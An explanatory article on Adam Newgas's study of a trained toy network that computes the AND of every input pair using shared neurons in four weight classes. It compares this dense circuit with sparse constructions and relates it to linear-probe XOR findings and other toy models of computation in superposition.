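# Adam Newgas (BorisTheBrave) on superposition and computation in toy neural networks

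## Who is Adam Newgas, and what problem did he take up?

Adam Newgas is a programmer who moved into AI safety research in 2025, after a career in financial software and a long sideline in game development. His main result concerns a small neural network that he trained to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs (1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise). The network uses far fewer neurons than there are pairs, and every neuron contributes to every answer, whereas in the best-known hand-designed solution each neuron is used for only some of the pairs.

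Newgas writes online as Boris The Brave. Much of his game development involves procedural generation, the use of algorithms to produce levels, maps and other content. He wrote DeBroglie, an open-source library for WaveFunctionCollapse, an algorithm that fills a grid with tiles according to rules about which tiles can be next to each other. His Tessera implements the same algorithm for the Unity game engine, and his library Sylves handles the geometry of grids. He had already dabbled in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, before he left his job after 16 years as a financial software engineer. He then spent a sabbatical "upskilling in AI Safety", as he wrote in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, partly by doing his own research projects. Newgas later commented that he had started them just to learn and hadn't thought much about producing serious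 work. He has since joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The pairwise-AND network came out of that sabbatical. Newgas described it in March 2025 in a LessWrong post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*. LessWrong is a forum where much AI safety research first appears. The paper *Compressed Computation* followed in July.

### Neurons, features and superposition

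A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers arriving from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Newgas uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron with two inputs therefore computes

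y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a picture contains a wheel. Newgas works with features that are either on (1) or off (0). The sparsity, s, is how many are on at once, and inputs are sparse when s is small compared with the total number of inputs, m.

If some error is acceptable, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own nearly orthogonal direction instead of its own dimension. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were often active together, but stored extra ones when features were sparse, using directions that were no longer at right angles.

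Three features in two dimensions illustrate how superposition works. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. The stored value is the sum of the arrows for the features that are on. The readout for a feature is the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −1/2.

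If only the first feature is on, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative values are interference, the noise that an active feature adds to other features' readings, and here a ReLU removes them. If the first and second features are both on, each lowers the other's reading, and the results are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU still keeps the right two features, at half strength. If all three are on, the arrows sum to zero and nothing can be recovered, so the scheme depends on sparsity. The overlaps in this example are large because there are only two dimensions. In several hundred dimensions they can be close to zero, and the number of directions that fit with such small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

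### Why computing is harder than storing

Apart from the final clean-up, that example uses only linear operations, adding arrows and then taking dot products. A linear readout can return the stored features or weighted sums of them, but not their AND. No constants a, b and c make a·v₁ + b·v₂ + c equal v₁ AND v₂ in all four cases. The case where both inputs are off requires c = 0, and the two cases where only one is on then require a = 0 and b = 0, so the formula gives 0 instead of 1 when both are on. The closest linear formula, (v₁ + v₂)/2 − 1/4, is off by 1/4 in every case.

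Computing these functions requires a non-linear step, and in these networks only the neurons are non-linear. A network that must compute many functions may therefore run short of neurons even when it has plenty of room to store the results. This matters because a network plausibly builds many features by combining simpler ones. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni, gives the example of a vision model that detects a car by computing "wheels at the bottom of the image" AND "windows at the top".

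Newgas divides the problem into two parts. Computation in superposition, in his usage, means working directly on features already stored in superposition, without first unpacking them into separate dimensions. Compressed computation means computing more non-linear functions than there are neurons, by having the functions share neurons. In his LessWrong post, he calls the second "computational superposition", which is easily confused with the first term. His paper instead uses "compressed computation", a term from a 2025 paper by Dan Braun and colleagues. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, their toy model appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

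Newgas studied networks that receive each input separately but have too few neurons for the computation. A network could instead have more than enough neurons but receive its inputs in superposition.

### The Universal-AND problem

The task itself he took from Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, who developed it with Lawrence Chan into a set of theorems. In the Universal-AND problem, or U-AND, a network receives m Boolean inputs v₁, …, vₘ, each 0 or 1, of which at most s are 1. One layer of d neurons computes

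y = ReLU(Wv + b),

where W holds the weights and b the biases. From the d activations in y, a linear readout z = Ry + c must then recover vᵢ AND vⱼ for every pair of different inputs. There are m(m−1)/2 such pairs. With m = 100 that comes to 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 outputs, and if three inputs are on, exactly three of those outputs should be 1.

The readout matrix R is very large, since it needs a weight from every neuron to every output. Newgas deliberately allows this because he treats the readout as a stand-in for whatever later layers of a bigger network might need. He restricts only d, the number of non-linear units. The original problem also includes a version in which the m inputs arrive in superposition. Newgas left that step out, and he uses it to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel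 and colleagues, 2024) uses "computation in superposition" for both versions.

With no limit on neurons, the problem is trivial. A neuron computing ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so one neuron per pair gives perfect answers. For m = 100 inputs this takes 4,950 neurons, and the number grows with the square of m. Any reduction in neurons has to come from sparsity. When only a few inputs are on, almost all of the ANDs are 0, and one neuron can serve many pairs that rarely interfere with each other.

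### The sparse construction

Hänni and colleagues turned this idea into a network with a provable error bound. They set each weight from an input to a neuron at random, to 1 with probability p = log²m/√d and to 0 otherwise, and gave every neuron a bias of −1. Each neuron therefore receives a random subset of the inputs. It outputs 0 if at most one of them is on, 1 if two are on, 2 if three are on, and so on.

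For a particular pair of inputs, say v₁ and v₂, a given neuron reads both with probability p², so about p²d = log⁴m neurons do. The readout for this pair is the plain average of those neurons' activations. If one of these neurons also reads k active inputs besides v₁ and v₂, its output is as follows.

| State of v₁ and v₂ | Correct answer | Output of a neuron that reads both |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 + k |
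| One on, one off | 0 | k |
| Both off | 0 | k − 1, or 0 if k is 0 |

The neuron is exactly right when k is 0, and its output is never too low, so only the overshoot needs bounding. A neuron in the group reads any given third input with probability p, and at most s inputs are on, so when at least one of the pair is on, the group's average overshoots by at most roughly s·p. When both are off, a neuron outputs something only if it reads at least two other active inputs, so the error is smaller still, of order p². Both p and the error shrink as d grows. By the theorem, for a fixed s, a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough to bring every output within ε of its correct value on every allowed input, except with negligible probability over the random choice of weights. This width grows far more slowly with m than the naive solution's m².

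Newgas points out that this proof depends on the sparse connections. Most neurons in a pair's group are connected to no other active input, so the proof only requires counting the minority that are. Those counts are sums of independent random choices, and standard probability bounds on such sums are tight enough to cover all the pairs at once. They also explain the size of p. If p were much smaller, some pairs would have no neuron that reads both inputs. In a dense network, every neuron has an appreciable weight for every input, so each active input disturbs every neuron, and the right answer depends on the disturbances cancelling across many neurons. That is harder to control, but it can be done. In the same paper, Hänni and colleagues also sketch a proof that a wide enough, fully dense layer of random weights drawn from a bell curve supports a readout for every AND.

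The theorem describes what happens as m becomes very large, and it offers little guidance at the scale of a toy model. Newgas mostly used 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. With those numbers and natural logarithms, the formula gives a p of about 0.67, so the "sparse" network would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs. Reducing p to 0.1 would require about 45,000 neurons, roughly nine times as many as the naive solution. A trained network of the size Newgas mostly used could therefore fail to match the sparse construction without contradicting the theorem.

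In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) proved that computing m′ output features, such as m′ chosen ANDs, takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters when inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. They also built a network that comes close to these limits, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′ log²m′ parameters. Representing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, so computing them takes exponentially more neurons than representing them. The lower bound does not apply to Newgas's version of the problem, which is easier because each input and each output has its own dimension.

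These results concern weights chosen by hand or drawn at random for the sake of a proof. Newgas set out to learn whether ordinary training would produce anything similar, a question that had received little attention. He built the U-AND network, trained it on sparse random inputs, and examined what it had learned.

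## How does the trained network compute every AND at once?

For any pair of inputs, the neurons in Newgas's trained network fall into four classes that respond differently to that pair. The readout obtains the AND by adding two of the classes and subtracting the other two. Every neuron belongs to one of these classes for every pair, so the same neurons can compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs at once.

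### The experiment

Newgas trained the neuron layer, y = ReLU(Wv + b), and the readout layer, z = Ry + c, together. He used m = 100 inputs, d = 1,000 neurons and s = 3 active inputs, except when varying one of them. The readout has m² = 10,000 outputs because, for convenience, it includes every pair in both orders and an unused entry for each input paired with itself. R therefore has 10 million weights, compared with 100,000 in W.

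Each training example had exactly three inputs on, chosen at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, 3 then had both inputs on, 291 had one on and 4,656 had neither, so a network that always output 0 would be right for all but 3 pairs. To discourage this, Newgas weighted the root-mean-square loss so that the cases 0∧0, 1∧0 and 1∧1 contributed equally. A pair with both inputs on therefore counted as much as 97 pairs with one on, or 1,552 pairs with neither. He justified the weighting by arguing that the pressure on different outputs would be uneven in a larger network too.

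He also applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and trained each network for "6000 epochs of 10k batches". *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that the resulting pattern appears "with sufficient overtraining".

The pattern is simple. Each neuron gives every input one of only two weights, a positive one, u, or a negative one, l, and which input gets which looks random. Newgas gives these values as representative:

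- u = 0.1, with probability p = 0.75
- l = −0.25, with probability 1 − p = 0.25

He calls this the binary weighted circuit. Unlike the sparse construction, it has no weights close to zero. The positive and negative weights nearly balance, with an average of 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

Only the signs and the ratio of u and l matter, because the readout can rescale everything. The weights in the trained networks tend to be around 1/√d, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. Newgas describes the split between the two weights, set by p, as roughly even in one place and uses three to one in another. He does not explain why training settles on the values it does, but in a comment under the post he wrote that a skewed split "seems advantageous for an unknown reason".

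Newgas found the same design at almost every width he tried, from 20 neurons to 10,000, with more noise as the number of neurons fell. It persisted even at d = 4,950, where he saw no sign of the network giving each pair its own neuron, though it could have done so and made no errors.

More active inputs did break the pattern. From about s = 10, and especially when d was no larger than m, training produced what Newgas calls degenerate solutions. In one of these, the output for a pair is roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ), which doesn't compute AND, since it gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for no, one and two active inputs. The factor 0.4 is the least-squares fit when the three cases count equally. In the other, W stayed at its initial random values and training changed only the readout. Mixing different values of s in the training data only made the weights less neatly two-valued. Newgas also forced the two-valued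 pattern on the network from the start, expecting it to train easily with so few free parameters, but it converged more slowly than the unrestricted version.

### Four classes of neuron

Take the pair v₁ and v₂. A neuron gives each of them either u or l, which makes four classes:

- Class A gives both inputs the positive weight.
- Class B1 gives v₁ the positive weight and v₂ the negative one.
- Class B2 gives v₁ the negative weight and v₂ the positive one.
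- Class C gives both inputs the negative weight.

Their shares are p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². With 1,000 neurons and p = 0.75, that is about 562 neurons in class A, 188 each in B1 and B2, and 62 in class C. (The paper prints class C's share as p(1 − p), but the four shares would then add up to 1.125.)

Suppose for now that no other input is on, and set the bias b to 0.05, as Newgas does in his worked example. A class B1 neuron computes ReLU(0.1v₁ − 0.25v₂ + 0.05). With only v₁ on, this is 0.15. With both on, the sum is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The other classes work the same way.

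| Neuron output | Both off | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly v₁ AND v₂. Without the ReLU, the four classes would be linear functions of the inputs, and A + C − B1 − B2 would be zero in all four cases.

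The letters in the formula stand for class averages, so the readout divides each class's total weight of 4 among its neurons. A class A neuron gets about 0.007, a B1 or B2 neuron about −0.021 and a class C neuron about 0.064. Newgas plotted the trained readout weights for one pair in a 2,000-neuron network and found this pattern, with the largest individual weights in the small class C. In a network trained with 50 inputs on at once, where the binary weighted circuit does not form, the positively weighted class C neurons were missing.

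For a different pair, say v₁ and v₃, the same 1,000 neurons divide into classes differently. A neuron that was in class A for the first pair may be in B1 for the second. W is the same for both pairs, and only the row of R differs.

In practice other inputs are on too, and each adds 0.1 or −0.25 to every neuron. Newgas treats this interference as random noise that the readout averages away. It also does not bias the answer when the AND should be 0, because the neuron classes cancel in pairs. If v₂ is off, its weight makes no difference, so class A and B1 neurons have the same average output, as do B2 and C neurons, whichever other inputs are on. A − B1 and C − B2 therefore both average zero. If v₁ is off, A cancels B2 and C cancels B1 in the same way. This cancellation requires only that the other inputs' weights be unrelated to the neuron's class, and it holds for any values of u, l and b.

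When both inputs are on, nothing cancels, and interference slightly changes the scale. With one other input also on, three quarters of the class A neurons output 0.35 and the rest output 0, while the other three classes stay at 0. The class A average is 0.2625, so the reading is 1.05 instead of 1.

The remaining error comes from chance variation between neurons. For 1,000 neurons with random weights of this kind and three inputs on, the formula's typical error is about 0.03 when both members of the pair are on, 0.06 when one is on and 0.12 when neither is. The error is largest when neither is on because all four classes then respond to the other inputs, and the 62 heavily weighted class C neurons are too few to average out well. A trained readout can do better because training fits it to the actual weights.

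Hänni and colleagues use the same signs in their proof for dense random layers. Their readout counts a neuron positively if its weights for the two inputs have the same sign and negatively if the signs differ. Newgas's contribution was to find a particularly clean form of this arrangement in a network that had learned both layers.

### Any other truth table

The same four classes can produce any function of v₁ and v₂, so nothing in W is specific to AND. The table shows how to find the readout weights. Only class A responds when both inputs are on, so that column determines A's weight. The column with only v₁ on then determines B1's weight, the column with only v₂ on determines B2's, and the column with both off determines C's.

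For XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, the output must be 0 when both are on, so class A gets no weight. With only v₁ on, B1 has to turn 0.15 into 1, which takes a weight of 1/0.15 = 20/3, and B2 needs the same weight. When both inputs are off, B1 and B2 together contribute 0.05 × 40/3, so class C needs a weight of −40/3 to cancel it.

| Function to read out | A | B1 | B2 | C | Sum of squared weights, 1,000 neurons |
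|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 0.27 |
| v₁ AND v₂ | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 0.46 |
| v₁ OR v₂ | 4 | 8/3 | 8/3 | −28/3 | 1.50 |
| v₁ XOR v₂ | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 3.32 |

Newgas's paper gives the formula for v₁ as 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C, but with the labels in his truth table, that formula returns v₂. For example, when only v₁ is on, it gives 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.15 = 0. Swapping B1 and B2, as in the table here, corrects the formula without changing the size of the weights, so his argument about XOR still holds.

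The method extends to three inputs, with eight classes of neuron for the eight possible input combinations. But the error grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Newgas expects real networks to build more complicated functions over several layers.

### Do readable XORs make linear probes unreliable?

Newgas thought the circuit might help explain why linear probes can detect XORs of features in language models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had claimed that if probes can detect two features in a language model, they can also detect their XOR. Sam Marks (2024) set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks took true and false statements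 about where cities are, some of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained the word "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for that information. Marks concluded that Shah was right.

The result held in every case Marks tried, but one commenter, using a different model and product reviews, reached only 75% accuracy. A probe that detects OR would also score 75% on XOR, since the two differ in one case out of four.

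Marks worried that such XORs would stop probes from generalising. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature a using only examples in which feature b is off. On those examples a and a XOR b are identical, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns. If the activations vary equally along both directions, the probe will learn an even mixture of the two. Once b is on, the two parts cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. This would happen for any feature that was constant in the training data, however irrelevant. Yet probes often do generalise. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, though probes trained on plain statements generalised less well to negated ones.

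Newgas's first explanation for readable XORs is that they are a by-product. If a network has any reason to compute some logical function of two features, the circuit that makes that function readable makes all the others readable too. The two features need not be related. If a network has to solve two separate sets of AND problems, it may be most efficient to spread both over all the neurons, and a readout could then combine an input from one set with an input from the other.

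Hänni and colleagues had already suggested a similar explanation, that Marks might be seeing the effect of their theorem about random layers. One of Marks's controls is hard to reconcile with their suggestion, because when Marks shuffled the weights within LLaMA-2-13B, probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", but no longer their XOR beyond the 75% baseline. On either explanation, finding an XOR with a probe is little evidence of whether the model uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about ANDs in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because random networks make those readable too.

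His second answer concerns generalisation. In the toy circuit, reading v₁ takes much smaller weights than reading XOR. With 1,000 neurons, the sum of the squared weights for XOR is about 12 times that for v₁, or between 6 and 7 times if the readout can also add a constant. Probes are usually trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so Newgas expects them to favour v₁ and still work when v₂ is on. He notes that the preference can reverse for some values of p if the penalty is on the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

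A real probe would not have to choose between the two formulas, because training on examples with v₂ off constrains only two of the four cases. Ignoring interference, the formula with the smallest squared weights that fits those two cases is 5A + (5/3)B1 − 5B2 − (5/3)C. When v₂ is on, this probe outputs 0 if v₁ is off and 1.25 if v₁ is on, so it still detects v₁. With a free constant, the two outputs become 0.48 and 1.35, which are in the right order, but 0.48 is only just below the natural cut-off of 1/2. The toy model therefore supports Newgas's prediction, but by a smaller margin than the comparison of weights suggests.

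It remains a prediction from a toy model. Newgas did not test it by training probes on restricted data, and the later evidence from language models is indirect. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed that an unregularised probe puts large weights on directions along which the activations barely vary, and that ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, suppresses those directions. They then trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B and tested each probe by changing the activations along its direction. The unregularised probe fitted the data better, but changing the activations along its direction moved the model's answers no closer to the intended decade than making no change. With a well-chosen penalty, the intervention reduced the error by about half.

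This supports the regularisation half of Newgas's argument. Reading a direction with little variation takes large weights, and Marks had found that the XOR of "Alice:" and "not" varied much less than either feature alone. But Emneby and colleagues did not study XORs or test whether probes generalise to new conditions.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a case of the failure Marks feared. They trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated statements. The probes generalised well in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 they rated almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. In the early layers, the activations varied most along a direction that represents the XOR of truth and negation, separating true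 from false in plain statements and doing the reverse in negated ones. At layer 7, this direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, against about 10% for a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement.

Whether this contradicts Newgas's prediction depends on which feature counts as the XOR. If a is the XOR of b and c, then b is equally the XOR of a and c. In early layers, the model may represent whether the city and the country match, which is the same as truth in a plain statement and the opposite of truth in a negated one. The model then has to compute truth from the match and the "not", and truth is the feature that takes larger weights to read. On that reading, Newgas's argument also predicts the failure, because regularisation favours whichever feature the layer receives directly, which may not be the one the probe's designer intended.

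## Why is the circuit dense, and is it computation in superposition?

Newgas gives two reasons why training might produce a dense circuit rather than a sparse one. Weight decay should favour spreading a calculation over many neurons, and a readout that averages over more neurons has less noise.

### Weight decay

Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so a total readout weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it is on a single connection, but only 0.1 if it is split equally across ten. However, the penalty also includes the weights going into the neurons, and using more neurons adds more of these weights. If a ReLU neuron is split into n identical copies, with every weight and bias divided by √n, both the output and the total penalty stay the same. Spreading a calculation across more neurons therefore reduces the penalty only if different outputs share those neurons.

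In the U-AND problem, pairs of inputs share neurons even when the network has 4,950, enough for each pair to have its own. In a footnote to *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas suggests that weight decay is the reason. Comparing the weight penalties supports this. A neuron dedicated to one pair needs two input weights and two readout weights, because the outputs list each pair in both orders. With weights of 1, the total penalty for 4,950 such neurons is 19,800, ignoring biases. The binary weighted circuit, with the representative weights and readout formula from the previous section, has a penalty of about 6,500 if its two layers are scaled to minimise it.

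Weight decay can explain why the network doesn't dedicate neurons to pairs, but not why every neuron is connected to every input, because a moderately sparse circuit has nearly the same penalty as the dense one. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is connected to a random tenth of the inputs, and the readout for a pair averages the ten or so neurons connected to both members. The penalty is about 6,300, slightly less than for the dense circuit.

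### Averaging out the noise

For his second explanation, Newgas estimates how much noise reaches the output of each circuit. Let X be the total that the other active inputs add to a neuron. There are at most s of them, and each adds u with probability p or l with probability 1 − p, so

Var(X) = (u − l)² · s · p(1 − p).

The ReLU changes this variance by a factor that has no simple formula. Newgas calls it β and assumes that it is a constant.

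In the sparse construction, u = 1 and l = 0, and the readout averages the dp² neurons that read both members of the pair. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so

Var(sparse) = β · s · p(1 − p) / (dp²) = β · s(1 − p) / (dp).

Substituting p = log²m/√d gives an error of order s/(√d · log²m).

The dense circuit's readout uses all d neurons, in four classes. Newgas puts the total weight of each class at about ±4√s, instead of the ±4 in the simple truth table. The √s is there because more active inputs spread the neurons' totals over a wider range, while the differences between the classes stay the same size and so need more amplification. A class of n neurons then contributes n · (4√s/n)² = 16s/n to the sum of squared readout weights. Adding up the four classes and multiplying by the variance of one neuron gives

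Var(dense) = 16β · (u − l)² · s² / (d · p(1 − p)).

Since p is now a constant, this is of order s²/d. With u = 0.1, l = −0.25 and p = 0.75, it is about 10.5βs²/d.

The dense error falls faster with width because the sparse construction uses the same number of neurons for each pair however wide the network is. That number is dp², which the construction's formula for p sets to log⁴m, or about 450 when m = 100. The dense circuit uses every neuron for every pair, but its error has an extra factor of s. From these rates, Newgas concludes that the dense circuit is more efficient when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

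His own experiment does not meet this condition. With m = 100, d = 1,000 and natural logarithms, √d/log²m is 31.6/21.2, or about 1.5, and s was 3. Including the constants makes the comparison much worse for the dense circuit:

| Neurons (m = 100, s = 3) | p in the sparse construction | Estimated variance, sparse | Estimated variance, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.0015β | 0.094β |
| 4,950 | 0.30 | 0.0014β | 0.019β |
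| 100,000 | 0.067 | 0.0004β | 0.0009β |
| 471,000 | 0.031 | 0.0002β | 0.0002β |

By these formulas, the dense circuit does better only above about 471,000 neurons, which is 95 times the number needed to give each pair its own neuron. With base-10 logarithms, Newgas's settings do meet his condition, but the dense circuit still does better only above about 16,800 neurons. The asymptotic argument therefore doesn't explain why training produced a dense circuit with 1,000 neurons.

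It also leaves out the sparse construction's main error, which is systematic because other active inputs can only raise its readings. With a p of 0.67 and three inputs on, the average reading is 1.05 when neither member of the pair is on, 1.34 when one is and 1.67 when both are. The correct answers are 0, 0 and 1. The readings rise in nearly equal steps, so no rescaling can turn them into an AND, and the sparse construction, built to its formula, doesn't work at this size.

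A fairer comparison is with the sparse circuit at p = 0.1. With three inputs on, its typical error, systematic and random combined, is about 0.14 when both members of the pair are on, compared with 0.06 for the dense circuit. When one member is on, the errors are 0.24 and 0.06, and when neither is on, they are 0.06 and 0.12. If the three cases count equally, as they do in Newgas's loss, the overall error is about 0.16 for the sparse circuit and 0.08 for the dense one, and no other value of p reduces the sparse circuit's error much. So Newgas's intuition about averaging seems right at the size he studied, even though his formula doesn't show it.

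These figures use fixed readout formulas, and training the readout would reduce both errors. Newgas says he has not rigorously proved his approximations, and he had not yet checked whether the trained networks' loss follows his variance formula.

### How much did training contribute?

A layer of random weights already mixes every input into every neuron. To see how much the learned weights add, Newgas froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the loss was higher by only a constant factor.

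A commenter on Newgas's post pointed out that Hänni and colleagues already had a dense construction, a layer of random weights drawn from a bell curve, whose readout uses the same plus and minus signs as his. That layer has no biases, and its weights are centred on zero. When both inputs are on, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs, so the totals vary more widely among the same-sign neurons. The ReLU keeps only positive totals, so the same-sign neurons also have a higher average output, and the difference between the two groups' averages signals the AND.

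For a fixed s, the error of this random layer shrinks roughly as 1/√d, so its square shrinks as 1/d, the rate Newgas estimated for the learned circuit. Newgas replied that the exact distribution of weights probably makes little difference. He said two-valued weights have an advantage because none are close to zero, so every neuron contributes fully to every output.

He also offers an alternative reading of his results, in which a linear readout of the neurons can already recover any Boolean function of sparse on/off features, with some error, if those features are stored in sufficiently random directions. The frozen-weights test favours this reading. The network mostly needed to learn which neurons to add and which to subtract. The test also weakens the idea that training selected a dense circuit over a sparse one, since the network started out dense and could do well without changing its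 first layer.

Whether this is computation in superposition depends on the definition. In Newgas's usage it is compressed computation, because each input and each output has its own dimension. It counts as computation in superposition under the broader definition, which is computing more non-linear functions than there are neurons, because 1,000 neurons give approximate answers for 4,950 ANDs. The frozen network also meets that definition, so we can learn little about what training has found from the fact that a network meets it.

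### Other trained toy models

An earlier candidate for a trained example, Braun and colleagues' network of 50 neurons for 100 ReLUs, turned out to be misleading. The obvious strategy for such a network is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.083 per active input. Their network did better. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the gain to a side effect of the architecture. The network stored its inputs in directions that were not quite orthogonal, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried the resulting interference to the output. This was equivalent to training a plain network on the target

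y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes other inputs into each answer. Without M, the gain disappeared. It grew with the size of M, up to a point, and a network trained with M fell back to the 50-input strategy's loss as soon as training continued without it.

Heimersheim, the senior researcher on that paper, later got a similar network to compute all 100 functions. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, the network still learned only half of the functions. Under the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than that of the 50-input strategy. The fourth power encourages this because it penalises concentrated errors more heavily than squared error does. Splitting a squared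 error evenly between two outputs halves the fourth-power loss but leaves the squared loss unchanged.

The network they found is not dense. Each input has a weight of about 0.34 to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons and about −0.02 to the rest. These few neurons identify the input. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every case they tried. They say the result appears to be a trained instance of the sparse codes that Hänni and co-authors had proposed. Newgas had looked for such an instance and not found one.

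| | Newgas | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100, each 0 or 1, three on at once | 100, each between −1 and 1, two non-zero on average |
| Neurons | 1,000 | 50 |
| Functions | AND of each of 4,950 pairs | ReLU of each input |
| Readout weights | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Loss | Squared error, with the three cases weighted equally | Fourth power of the error |
| Neurons used for each function | All | 5 to 7 |

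The two networks differ in too many ways to be certain why one is dense and the other sparse. The loss is probably not the whole explanation, since Newgas's weighting also stops the network from neglecting the outputs that are hard to get right. The task may matter more. When each output depends on one input, every other input that a neuron reads only adds interference. But a neuron that reads more inputs can help with more pairs when the network has to compute the AND of every pair, and Newgas's very large readout can combine the neurons differently for each pair.

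Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) provide some support for this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained small networks on formulas such as "(x₃ AND x₆) OR (x₂ AND x₄)", which need only certain ANDs. The networks sent the inputs of each required AND to a shared group of neurons, and those groups overlapped. When the formulas had too many terms for the groups to fit, accuracy broke down. Training on only some of the pairs would show whether Newgas's circuit also becomes sparse, but he has not tried this.

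Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, confirmed that the choice of loss has a large effect. They trained 400 small networks and measured the interference between features under the best linear readout. Interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training on squared error, but almost exactly the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error. Random codes also came within 0.05% of the minimum, so low interference, like readable ANDs, does not prove learning.

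Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that no toy model of computation in superposition had arisen through training until "very recently", and cite Gibson (2026), *Neural networks learn bloom filters*. Gibson trained a network to take a small set of tokens and give each equal probability. The network learned to assign each token a random-looking group of neurons, and to recognise a token by checking whether its whole group was active. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that wasn't stored.

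Under Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's own definition, which is the broader one, the first trained network to compute in superposition came before 2026. Newgas posted *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* in March 2025, and Adler and colleagues published their trained networks that April. Shi and colleagues also count a 2022 network in which Elhage and colleagues trained shared neurons to compute absolute values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite neither Newgas nor the 2025 paper by Adler and colleagues, and they give no reason for excluding them, so the omission looks like an oversight.

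### Are sparse circuits the wrong thing to look for?

Interpretability researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a small part of the network that produces it. Newgas argues that dense circuits are a problem for this approach, because if many noisy, shared calculations work better than a few isolated ones, there may be no small part to find.

His toy network behaves this way. Suppose v₁ and one unrelated input are on, and v₂ then switches on. According to the formulas for the four classes, about 560 of the 1,000 neurons change their output. The 200 most influential neurons account for only about three quarters of the change in the answer.

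Language models look very different on this measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and fixed the others at their average values. About 200 of the model's several hundred thousand neurons reproduced almost all of its preference for the correct verb, and disabling those neurons removed almost all of it. Neurons had looked less promising in earlier work partly because it measured each layer's output after the neurons' contributions had been mixed together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

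This is good reason not to expect language models to spread every calculation over most of their neurons. It doesn't rule out calculations sharing neurons, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement can also matter for many other things. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network computes each function with only a few neurons, each of which also helps compute several others.

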